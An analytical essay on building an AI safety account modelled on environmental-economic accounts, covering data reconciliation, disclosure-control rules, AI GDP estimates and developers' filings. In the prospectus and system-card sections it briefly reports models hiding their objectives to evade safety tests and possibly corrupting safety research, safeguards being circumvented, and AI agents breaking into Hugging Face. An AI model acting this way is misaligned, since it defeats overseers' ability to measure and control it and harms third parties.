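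A combined presentation can also show spending beside results. Obst suggests reading pollution, ecosystem condition and protection spending together, to see whether the spending reduces pollution or improves the condition. The accounts should be designed to show either outcome, including a case where a country spends more on its rivers and the rivers get worse.

### When the sources disagree

Statistics Denmark compiles its energy accounts from sources including the Danish Energy Agency's statistics, foreign trade data, a census of energy use in manufacturing, records of energy tax refunds, and electricity meter readings. These sources will not agree perfectly, and the identities show where they differ.

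Suppose a satellite survey of the forest finds only 965 units of timber, 15 fewer than the account's closing stock of 980. Loggers may have cut more than they reported, foresters may have overestimated growth, the storm may have been worse than estimated, or the survey itself may be wrong.

The timber account alone cannot settle this. Suppose that sawmills, exporters and log yards together report 94 units of logs, when the recorded supply was only 80. The gap of 14 units is almost exactly what 15 extra units of felled timber would yield after loggers left some branches behind. Two independent gaps that match this closely point to unreported felling, so the compiler knows whom to ask. The UN Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting's *SEEA Central Framework Chapter 6 Integrating and presenting the accounts* (2012) calls this "data confrontation" and gives better data as one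 reason to organise information this way.

Obst describes accountants as refusing to accept two correct answers for the same stock in the same period. It is better for a specialist who knows the sources to reconcile the figures than for a minister to have to pick one. The drawback is that accountants sometimes adjust data that are sound on their own, and afterwards it is often unclear how much they had to change to make everything fit. Sometimes they leave the account unbalanced instead, and the size of the discrepancy is then a rough measure of quality. Large revisions that always go in the same direction are another warning sign.

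The check works only if the figures come from separate sources. If the foresters don't measure growth and instead calculate it as whatever makes the account balance, the account will balance every year, even when the other figures are wrong.

### Quantities without prices

Physical tables hold up better than monetary ones when people dispute values, because they don't need any. A standing forest or an ore deposit seldom changes hands, so accountants usually have to estimate its market price from the income they expect it to produce:

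value = sum over future years of (income in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which future money counts for less than present money. A deposit that will earn $10 million a year for 20 years is worth about $149 million at a rate of 3% and about $106 million at 7%. Reasonable economists defend both rates, and the choice between them does not affect the number of tonnes in the ground.

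Physical tables can also include things with no price. According to the UN Committee of Experts on Environmental-Economic Accounting, the physical accounts cover all the land in a country, including land with no economic value. If economists later agree on a better way to value a resource, they can apply it to the old quantities, whereas a statistical office that had published only dollar values would have to start again. The SEEA's monetary chapters on ecosystems have a lower status than its physical chapters, which is consistent with these advantages of physical accounts.

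Accounts in physical units still involve judgement, both in counting things and in choosing weights to add different things together. To combine greenhouse gases, Eurostat counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265. These weights come from climate science, but they depend on the choice of a 100-year horizon. The gases at least share an effect, warming, that scientists can measure. A stolen model and a chatbot that helped somebody attack a power station have no such common effect, so a safety account would do better to count them separately than to invent a conversion rate.

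### What a safety account would have to copy

One part of the design will not transfer. Material flows balance because mass and energy are conserved, but no law conserves risks or incidents, and a developer can have ten incidents one year and none the next without breaking any identity. Stock accounts are different. They need only consistent counting, so they would work for safety problems as well as for trees. Beyond that, a safety account on the SEEA pattern would need:

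- a reporting boundary that matches the financial statements, normally the whole corporate group, and a bridge table for any figure that covers less;
- the same financial year as the statements, with a stated adjustment when a test or an investigation runs across the year end;
- one defined unit in each table, and money only where somebody spent or received it, or where internal work has a recorded cost;
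- opening stocks that equal the previous year's closing stocks, and separate rows for real changes, for problems that better testing revealed, and for changes of category;
- a written test of purpose for safety spending, which says what happens to work that serves both safety and the product;
- a fixed reference level for any score, and recalculated earlier scores whenever the reference changes;
- published revisions and discrepancies, including the embarrassing ones;
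- at least two independent sources for any balance that is supposed to catch errors, which is likely to be the hardest requirement for a company that keeps all the records itself.

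## How statistical offices get their data, and why a sector with few firms is a problem

A statistical office has many sources, so it can check them against each other. Some of its information comes from firms that are legally required to provide it, and in return the law forbids the office from revealing what any one firm reported. This works well in an industry with hundreds of firms, but in an industry with five, one firm may be able to work out another's figure from a published total.

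### Surveys, records and estimates

*Regulation (EU) No 691/2011 on European environmental economic accounts* requires EU governments to combine surveys, administrative records and statistical estimates. SEEA tables elsewhere rely on much the same mix.

Statistical offices get data from business surveys and administrative records. National laws commonly make the main surveys compulsory. Administrative records are data that other agencies hold for their own purposes, such as tax returns and customs declarations. An office also needs a business register, a list of firms with their industry, size and location, to choose which firms to survey and to classify their answers by industry.

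Statistical offices estimate figures for firms that don't answer a survey. If 950 of a country's 1,000 sawmills answer, the office can estimate the other 50 from mills of similar size. This method doesn't work when there are only a handful of AI developers. If the largest of five doesn't answer, more than half the total may be missing, and there is no similar firm to base an estimate on.

Environmental accounts require few new surveys. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 691/2011 on European environmental economic accounts* (2025), compilers mostly reuse data that national authorities already have, including energy and transport statistics, satellite images, and wildlife records kept by volunteers. Some countries do survey firms that sell environmental goods and services, every year or every few years. The Commission estimates that a country needs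 six to nine full-time staff to compile all the accounts that EU law requires.

An AI safety account would cost much more to compile than an environmental one. Environmental accounts draw on decades of records from forest inventories, fuel taxes and pollution permits, which others set up for their own purposes. Few comparable public records exist for AI safety.

### Accounts required by law

The EU regulation sets up the environmental accounts as satellite accounts to the European System of Accounts, the EU's version of the SNA. It began in 2011 with three sets of tables, covering air emissions, environmental taxes and material flows, and amendments in 2014 and 2024 brought the total to nine.

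For each set, an annex specifies the coverage, units, layout and deadline. The emissions annex requires a bridge, like the Danish one, to the official national inventory. The forest annex requires opening and closing stocks, with a row called "balancing item" for any difference the other rows don't account for, so that a country cannot hide a discrepancy by spreading it over those rows. Countries must also send Eurostat a report on the quality of their data. Eurostat then has a month to ask for further information or a corrected set.

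The deadlines are long. Countries have 16 months after the end of the year to deliver figures on taxes and materials, 21 months for emissions, energy and forests, and 24 months for environmental protection spending. Emissions for 2024 were due in September 2026. Such a delay is tolerable for forests, which change slowly, but a frontier developer may have replaced its models several times by then. Eurostat shortens the wait by publishing its own estimates of quarterly greenhouse gas emissions after four and a half months.

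The duty of confidentiality comes from a separate law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009). Its fifth chapter, *Statistical Confidentiality* (2020), lets statistical offices use confidential data collected for European statistics only for statistical purposes, unless the respondent clearly agrees to another use. A tax inspector therefore cannot use a firm's survey answers against it.

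This protection would limit how a government could use safety data. Suppose a developer tells a statistical office in a survey that one of its models has a serious weakness it has not yet fixed. Under rules like these, the office could count the weakness in a total but could not pass the answer to a safety regulator for enforcement. Developers might answer more frankly under such rules, but a government that wants to act on individual reports needs to collect them separately under different rules.

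### Scattered, missing and late data

In December 2025 UNCEEA, the UN committee of experts in charge of the SEEA, counted 98 countries that compile SEEA accounts, up from 54 in 2014 and 94 in 2024 (*Results of the 2025 Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics*, 2026). The count is generous because it includes any country that compiled any part of the system in the previous five years, whether or not it published the result. Of the 98 countries, 71 publish at least one account on a regular schedule, 13 have published one without a regular schedule, and 14 have compiled one but published nothing.

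Countries also choose the accounts that are easier to compile. Energy accounts are the most common, and 68 countries compile them, while only 16 compile waste accounts. Among ecosystem accounts, 47 countries measure extent and 33 measure condition, but only 10 put a money value on ecosystems as assets.

Countries seem more likely to publish environmental-economic accounts regularly when the law requires it. In Europe and North America, where EU law binds many of the countries, 38 of the 39 countries that compile the accounts publish them regularly, compared with 6 of 19 in Africa. Money and staff probably explain some of the difference. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Global Assessment of Environmental-Economic Accounting and Supporting Statistics 2023* (2024) found that European and North American countries had an average of 5.6 full-time staff on these accounts, compared with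 just over four for all compiling countries.

The same survey found that more than one institution compiled the accounts in 47% of the countries that had them, not counting agencies that only supply data. *National Data Coordination Architectures*, a guide for countries that keep accounts of their oceans, describes the difficulty of collecting data from several bodies. The fisheries authority has the catch data, the maritime administration tracks the ships, and research institutes hold the ocean surveys. Each has its own legal mandate, collection cycle and confidentiality rules, so a compiler may need a separate agreement with each.

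A legal right to data also doesn't guarantee access to it. Members of an international group that promotes the statistical use of administrative records have reported trouble getting access since the group began in 2020, according to UN Women and the Global Partnership's *Advocacy Toolkit* (2025). Persuading the agencies that hold the records to share them remains a key concern.

Even the EU's compulsory system has gaps. Eight countries asked to start one or more of the newest accounts a year or two late, and the European Commission granted every request. Thirteen asked for more time to supply data on investment in climate change mitigation, so Eurostat will fill those gaps with modelled estimates. Otherwise, most countries deliver complete data on time, and the few that miss a deadline are usually days late.

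### When a total gives a firm away

After a statistical office collects its data, it must decide which figures it can publish without revealing what an individual firm reported. The risk is clearest when a cell (one entry in a table) covers only two firms, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls a respondent who does this an "internal attacker".

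Ireland's statistical office uses three rules to find unsafe cells, which Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, list. In general terms they are:

- Threshold rule: the office withholds a cell with fewer than a minimum number of respondents, commonly three.
- Dominance rule, or (*n*, *k*) rule: it withholds a cell if the largest *n* respondents account for more than *k*% of the total.
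- p% rule: it withholds a cell if one respondent could use the total to estimate another's figure to within *p*%.

Suppose five AI developers spend $900 million, $500 million, $60 million, $40 million and $20 million on safety in a year, and a statistical office wants to publish the total of $1,520 million. The cell has five respondents, so it passes a threshold of three.

The second-largest firm knows its own figure. It subtracts this from the total and treats the rest as an estimate of the largest firm's spending:

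1,520 − 500 = 1,020

(1,020 − 900) ÷ 900 = 13.3%

The second firm's estimate is too high by $120 million, the combined spending of the three small firms. That error is 13.3% of the true figure, so the office must withhold the total if *p* is 15 but can publish it if *p* is 10.

The second firm has the best view because it can remove the largest unknown amount from the total. The third firm, after subtracting its own $60 million, would have an estimate of $1,460 million, which is 62% too high. The largest firm could estimate the second firm's spending at $620 million, which is 24% too high. A statistician who applies the p% rule to a simple total therefore only has to test the second firm's estimate of the first. The office withholds the cell if:

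total − largest − second largest < (*p* ÷ 100) × largest

The dominance rule is a rougher test because it doesn't directly measure how closely a competitor could guess another firm's figure. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 85, the office would withhold the total, because the two largest firms account for 92% of it. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 75, the office could publish it, because the largest firm's share is 59%.

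The number of firms matters less than how unequal their spending is. If the same five firms each spent $304 million, the second firm's estimate of the first firm's spending would be four times the true figure, and the office could safely publish the total. A sector with few firms is risky mainly because one or two of them often dominate it.

The rules also assume that the second firm knows only its own figure. If it learned that the third firm had spent $60 million, perhaps from that firm's annual report, its estimate would fall to $960 million, within 7% of the truth. Voluntary disclosure by a small developer can therefore make a large developer's figure easier to estimate.

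### How one hidden figure hides others

Withholding a cell for one of these reasons is called primary suppression. It is rarely enough, because official tables add up. Suppose the five developers are all in California and the office has prepared this table of safety spending, in millions of dollars:

| | California | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 1,520 | 200 | 1,720 |
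| Other AI firms | 380 | 300 | 680 |
| Total | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 |

If the office removes only the 1,520, a reader can recover it by subtracting 380 from 1,900, or 200 from 1,720. So the office has to remove the 380 and the 200 too. It also has to remove the 300, because a reader could use it to recover the 200 from the column total and then the 1,520 from the row total. To protect one number, the office has to remove all four and publish only the totals.

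This further removal is called secondary or complementary suppression. The glossary *Statistical Disclosure Control* describes the aim as creating enough ambiguity around the risky cells while losing as little information as possible. A large table has many possible suppression patterns, so statistical offices use software such as τ-ARGUS to choose one. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) evaluates τ-ARGUS's methods.

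A reader can still work out from the remaining totals that the missing figure of 1,520 lies between 1,220 and 1,720. The second firm can subtract its own 500 and place the largest firm's figure between 720 and 1,220, which is from 20% below the true figure to 36% above it. That range is wide enough when *p* is 15.

More detail makes the problem worse. If a table split the five firms' spending among misuse, loss of control, accidents and security, perhaps only one or two firms would spend much in some of those categories. In ordinary industries, combining countries often helps. Under the EU regulation, countries send Eurostat even their confidential figures, so Eurostat can add up the figures for paper mills in many countries and may be able to publish a total that doesn't reveal any one firm's data. But there are few frontier developers worldwide, so combining countries would not add many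 firms.

### Consent and exceptions

Under EU law, an office may publish a revealing figure if the respondent clearly agrees. In the example with *p* at 15, only the largest firm is at risk, so the office could publish the total of $1,520 million with that firm's consent alone.

A developer that is proud of its safety budget might well agree to publication. But if the table counted serious incidents at each firm, the firm with the most incidents would be the most exposed and have the least reason to consent. A system that depends on consent would therefore tend to publish the flattering totals and omit the others.

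The alternative is a statutory exception. *Statistical Confidentiality* describes one in which a specific EU law sets conditions for publishing results that might identify a respondent, and the office alters the results to protect any respondent that asks. If a respondent doesn't ask, the office can publish the results unaltered. A legislature could go further and require each developer to publish its own figures, although whether this avoids the data-access problem depends on who prepares and checks them.

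### AI accounts built from outside

Some economists have tried to measure AI production without waiting for developers to disclose their financial data. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) set out how an AI satellite account might work in three steps: find the relevant products in BEA's supply and use tables, isolate the share that is AI, and calculate which industries produce it.

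The second step is the hard one, because no product category in the tables consists only of AI. How finely the tables divide products depends as much on history as on importance. For example, they distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have one general category for engineering services.

The BEA economists find serious drawbacks in all the possible sources. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. A private data firm's estimate of revenue from AI hardware and software may cost too much. Surveys for the National Science Foundation covered AI in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but have not covered it consistently since. Annual reports to the SEC are free, but their detail changes from year to year and they may not separate American production from foreign.

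An advantage of having few firms is that if a few listed companies make most AI chips, their annual reports may cover a large part of the market, even though the same concentration would force a statistical office to suppress a total from its own survey. Highfill and colleagues discuss concepts but give no estimate. They also suggest reusing data sources from BEA's digital economy account, which the agency had dropped six months earlier.

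In May 2026, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada estimated in *Measuring the AI Economy* that the "AI GDP" of the United States was about $250 billion in 2025. They imagine that all AI data centres and laboratories are on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it buys. Much of this activity is already counted in ordinary GDP under headings such as cloud computing and software, so the full $250 billion is not additional to it.

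The calculation starts with electricity. From projections of data centres' power use and data on which chips they contain, Korinek and McKelvey estimate how many hours the chips ran. They multiply the hours by rental prices to get $219 billion of computing. Half of this they assign to training and research, and half to inference, the running of finished models for users. They then assume that companies sell inference for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. The rest is subtraction:

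| Component, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | +109.58 |
| Revenue from AI services | +164.38 |
| Data centre labour | −0.38 |
| Electricity | −11.90 |
| Labour for AI services | −10.96 |
| AI GDP | 250.72 |

Korinek and McKelvey call these calculations rough, and the two decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. The equal split rests on anecdotal evidence. If training took 60% of the computing instead, the same arithmetic would give about $242 billion. The markup matters more, since raising it from 1.5 to 2 would give about $306 billion. Rental prices are another weak point because the calculation holds them constant over time for each type of chip and uses the lowest contract rate. As a check, the economists made a separate estimate from global chip sales. After allowing for the difference in geography, they found that the two estimates broadly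 agreed.

Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates are even more fragile. In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,600%, because the price of a given level of performance fell so fast. They measure performance by scores on standard tests, and acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a policy brief from the same month, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urged statistical agencies to begin AI satellite accounts now. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. The brief discloses this and states that he did the research in his academic and think-tank posts. It relies on outside data and describes its visibility into AI companies' margins as limited.

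Neither project measures safety or was designed to. A chip testing a model for dangerous behaviour draws the same power as one training a better product, and the estimate would count both as research computing. If a developer moved a tenth of its research computing from safety to new features, its contribution to AI GDP would not change. Electricity data are even less useful for counting incidents or unresolved problems, which a compiler would have to find in public reports or the developers' records.

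## What AI developers' financial statements show about safety

Economists can estimate AI production from electricity and chips, but they need a developer's own financial records to find out what it spends on safety. Anthropic published financial statements on 26 October 2026 in its prospectus, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also contains a long list of risks and describes the company's legal duty, as a "public benefit corporation", to people other than its shareholders. A safety account might draw on any of these disclosures.

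### Anthropic's income statement

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs must have been about $16.98 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.945 billion of that, a little over half.

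The reported figure for research and development is $9.74 billion. If that is right, it must overlap with the compute figure:

8.945 + 9.74 = 18.685

18.685 − 16.979 = 1.706

Together the two expenses exceed total operating costs by $1.7 billion, so at least that much spending is counted in both. The overlap is probably much larger, because the total also includes costs in neither category, such as sales staff, lawyers and office rent. If those came to $2 billion, for example, the overlap would be $3.7 billion.

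The likely reason is that compute is a type of cost, while research is a purpose:

| | Research and development | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training a new model | Answering customers' requests |
| Everything else | Researchers' pay | Sales staff's pay |

Safety work would appear in all four cells. A developer uses computing to test a new model for dangerous abilities and to scan customers' requests for misuse, and it pays both safety researchers and the staff who close abusive accounts. Estimating safety spending as a share of the research line would therefore miss some of it, and adding a share of the compute line would count some of it twice.

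Press reports and analysts' summaries of the prospectus don't give a separate figure for safety spending. That is weak evidence that the prospectus doesn't contain one, since reporters and analysts could easily miss a note in a 335-page document. But American accounting rules don't require companies to disclose this figure.

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss had little to do with running the business. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the company did. Accountants treat that increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. This suggests that accountants will put a value on something very large and uncertain, provided it is a claim on the company.

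### What the accounting rules require

Under US GAAP, a company generally counts research and development as an expense when it does the work. Suppose a developer spends $300 million this year developing a monitoring system that it will use for three years. The full $300 million reduces this year's profit, and the system never appears as an asset on the balance sheet. The SNA has treated research as investment since 2008, so a national accountant would record the system as an asset and spread its cost over the three years. A safety account that has to agree with the company's statements would need to follow the company's method, so it could show the developer's annual spending but not the value of the safeguards it had built up.

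The company must disclose its total research expense but does not have to break it down by subject. Two other rules require more detail, but neither is likely to result in a separate figure for safety.

One disclosure rule concerns segments, the parts of a business whose results top management reviews separately. Listed companies must disclose the significant expenses that management regularly sees for each segment, even if they have only one. Anthropic might have to publish a figure for safety spending if its chief executive regularly received one and the amount was large enough, but a company that never compiles such a figure has none to publish.

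The other rule takes effect with annual reports for 2027. Companies will have to break down their main expense lines into employee pay, depreciation and a few other types of cost. Readers will then learn how much of Anthropic's research expense was pay, but not whether those employees worked on making models safer or faster.

A company may still volunteer its own figures. Anthropic, for example, reports an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion for the same half-year in which it made an operating loss of $693 million. SEC rules allow such figures but require a reconciliation, a table that starts from the official number and lists every adjustment. Anthropic's adjustments total about $2.3 billion. A reconciliation serves the same purpose as the Danish bridge table for emissions, and a developer could use one to connect a safety total to its income statement.

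Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a measure of how the company divides its computing among different uses, but it is separate from the financial statements. If Anthropic reconciled this measure with its $8.945 billion of compute expense, it would have the start of a satellite table.

### Ninety-four pages of warnings

Anthropic is much more forthcoming about safety in the risk factors section, which takes up 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SEC rules require companies to describe the material factors that make their shares a risky investment. Like most companies, Anthropic writes about competitors and regulation, but it also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

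Some of the warnings are specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several:

- Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to catch it.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".
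- After a catastrophic incident no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, might have the capacity to cover the harm.

The second warning matters most for a safety account, because a condition account depends on measurement. If models learn to hide bad behaviour from the tests, their scores will improve while the models stay the same or get worse. Whoever compiles the account would then need separate evidence of how reliable the tests are.

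Still, Anthropic wrote only that the ability to measure alignment "may" decline, so the warning holds whether that ability declines or improves. Nobody can score it afterwards or compare it with last year's, as they could with a forecast or a measurement. A measurement would be something like "our monitors caught 92% of planted violations in January and 85% in June". A forecast would need a probability and a date, such as a 60% chance that the rate will be below 80% by next June.

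Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves, so the length of the section does not measure danger. A shareholder who loses money and sues will have a weaker case if the prospectus warned of exactly what happened, which gives lawyers more reason to add warnings than to remove them.

Risk factors sometimes contain facts, and the law encourages this. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew of a real case. This may be why Anthropic's wording on safeguards covers the past as well as the future. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could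 meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. These disclosures show that people have got past the safeguards, but not how often or whether it happened more in 2026 than in 2025.

Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. This figure is the closest thing to a safety statistic in the prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the nine-month total was about $33 billion and these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

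This figure for revenue linked to violations covers a defined period and can be tied to the revenue line, which is more than most safety disclosures provide. But it is a poor measure of danger. Some outside experts think much of the revenue came from distillation, in which somebody queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. Distillation may be a serious commercial problem, and perhaps a security problem, but it is very different from an attack on a power station. Revenue also gives violations the wrong weights, since a distiller may spend millions of dollars while somebody looking for help with a pathogen might spend only a few. A safety account would have to divide the violations by type and count cases as well as dollars.

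Critics disagree about how candid the section is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, thinks the prospectus warns investors "with unusual zeal". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. Both could be right, because 94 pages can cover nearly every kind of risk and still give readers very little idea of how large each one is.

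### When harm to others counts

The prospectus describes all these harms as possible costs to Anthropic, which follows from the document's purpose. Two rules apply the same test to past events.

The rule on loss contingencies covers losses that depend on a future event, such as a court verdict. If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company must record it as an expense immediately. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note. If the chance is remote, the company usually needn't mention it. General business risks don't qualify, so a developer cannot record an expense in advance for the catastrophes it warns about.

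The other rule is materiality. The US Supreme Court has told companies to judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company as a whole.

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a group of hospitals, and the hospitals and their patients lose $400 million. The hospitals sue, and the developer's lawyers think there is a 5% chance that it will have to pay $200 million. The loss isn't probable, so the developer records no expense, and if the lawyers consider 5% remote, it may not disclose the lawsuit in a note either. The expected cost is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, which is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on its operations in six months. A safety account would count the attack as one serious incident regardless of who paid.

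The same harm can stop being material just because the developer has grown, although a larger developer's failures probably affect more people. A lawsuit that cost $50 million would have been 4.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 0.3% in the first half of 2026. A safety account should base its threshold on the size of the harm, so that the threshold stays the same from year to year.

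However, the SEC's staff warn companies not to rely on percentages alone when judging materiality. An attack on hospitals might well frighten customers or bring new regulation, which investors would want to know about. Harm to outsiders can also become an ordinary liability if the victims have a good enough legal claim. In September 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to the settlement of a class action against Anthropic over its use of copyrighted books. Copyright lies outside the safety account described here, but the case illustrates how a harm gets into the statements. The victims were identifiable, knew what had happened and could sue. Victims of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used an AI model, or which company developed it.

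For the worst harms, a developer's financial statements could record at most the destruction of the company, and its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so if a court somehow held it responsible for $2 trillion of damage, it could not pay most of that amount. Victims and governments would bear the rest, which is why the warning about insurers matters to people who will never own the stock.

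Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the costs AI imposes on everyone else. He offers as a model a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, which identifies who bore the costs and whether remedies exist. He argues that these costs could eventually fall on shareholders too. That argument could undermine his proposal, because costs that are likely to affect shareholders materially already belong in the prospectus. The better argument for a separate document is that some costs will never fall on shareholders.

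The register also covers harms from AI in general, so it cannot serve as one developer's account until somebody decides which harms are that developer's. Its entries include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing material for an AI company. These people were harmed, but it is hard to see how the Dutch case belongs in Anthropic's accounts.

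### The other developers

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by late 2026, but its audited statements for 2025 reached the press anyway. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The main figures, in billions of dollars, look like this beside Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, all of 2025 |
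|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Operating costs | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 60.4 |

OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent $1.04, but these figures cover different periods, which matters a great deal in a business growing this fast. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.80 per dollar of revenue. Comparisons of safety spending would have the same problem. A safety budget set at a constant share of revenue might grow tenfold in a year, while one set at a constant share of costs would grow much less.

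Alphabet and Microsoft have published audited accounts for decades, and Meta for a little less, but their statements show less about frontier AI because it is only one part of each business. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet divided its results among Google's consumer services, its cloud business and a group of smaller ventures, and put the development of its general AI models under shared corporate activities. Meta reported its apps separately from its headsets and glasses. Each of Microsoft's three segments combined AI with older products. None of these divisions corresponds to a frontier developer or to its safety work.

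SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, combines an AI developer with rocket and satellite businesses. It also rents computing to Anthropic, so some of its AI-related revenue comes from a competitor. For a company like this, a safety account with the same boundary as the financial statements would cover much that is unrelated to AI. A compiler would do better to cover only the AI business and add a bridge table linking it to the group's totals. This requires the company to publish what the AI business earns and spends.

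Outsiders can also check the rental agreement by comparing the buyer's filings with the seller's, as national accountants compare supply with use. SpaceX's prospectus put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month. According to Fried, Anthropic says in its own prospectus that it now expects them to reach $3.1 billion a month because the deal has grown. Before Anthropic had published any accounts, Cape Fear Advisors found that other companies and funds had named it in 999 filings in a little over six months.

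The comparison isn't always possible, because each company decides what is material. Amazon named Anthropic in its accounts and gave the size of its investment. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic would use. It called the beneficiary "a customer" in its SEC filing, although it had named Anthropic in a press release. The SEC can challenge such choices. In May 2026, its staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract.

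Safety work seldom has a second party of this kind. When Anthropic's employees test a model on rented chips, the supplier's books show the rent but not what the chips were used for. The developer's books are then the only source for that information, and since safety isn't a line in the financial statements, the auditor has no particular reason to test how the company classified the spending.

### What public benefit corporations must report

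Delaware law also requires a different kind of report from Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. That status requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. In its prospectus, Anthropic defines that benefit as responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

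At least every two years, such a company must send its shareholders a statement covering the objectives its board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement, use anyone else's standards or hire an auditor, although its charter or bylaws can. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The people most affected by an accident couldn't sue under this law unless they owned enough stock.

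Anthropic exceeds the minimum by publishing its report and promising a new one every year. The first of the five goals in the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. This commentary provides some outside scrutiny, but it is not an audit opinion.

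In the foreword, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting" and offers figures as evidence. One is that defenders used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This figure is a flow, and an account would also show how many of those flaws had been fixed by the end of the year and the stock that remained open. Ideally, it would also report the flaws that attackers found with Claude, though Anthropic may not be able to count them.

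Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic's public benefit disclosures for describing effort rather than results. Legal experts and others interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) made the related point that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, so the same Delaware rules apply to it. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations and don't have to give their shareholders a public benefit statement.

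The leeway could also help a safety account. Without new legislation, Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors could adopt one as their standard for measuring progress, and the law would then require the company to report factual information under it. But the directors could replace the standard before the next report, and the Delaware statute would not require them to recalculate the old figures.

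## What AI developers report about safety outside their financial statements

AI developers disclose most of their safety information in documents that aren't linked to their financial statements. A system card describes one model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and the developer publishes it when releasing the model. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for assessing severe risks, and the developer publishes a new version when it changes those rules. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every few months, which assess its models together. Incident reports follow particular events. A safety account could take much of its information from these documents, but they differ too much in scope and date to be added up.

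### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. On 9 November the company replaced both versions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and published another card. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a change from the previous assessment.

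OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the revision, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one test related to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The same warning would apply to a zero in a safety account, because it could mean either that nothing went wrong or that no test would have caught a failure.

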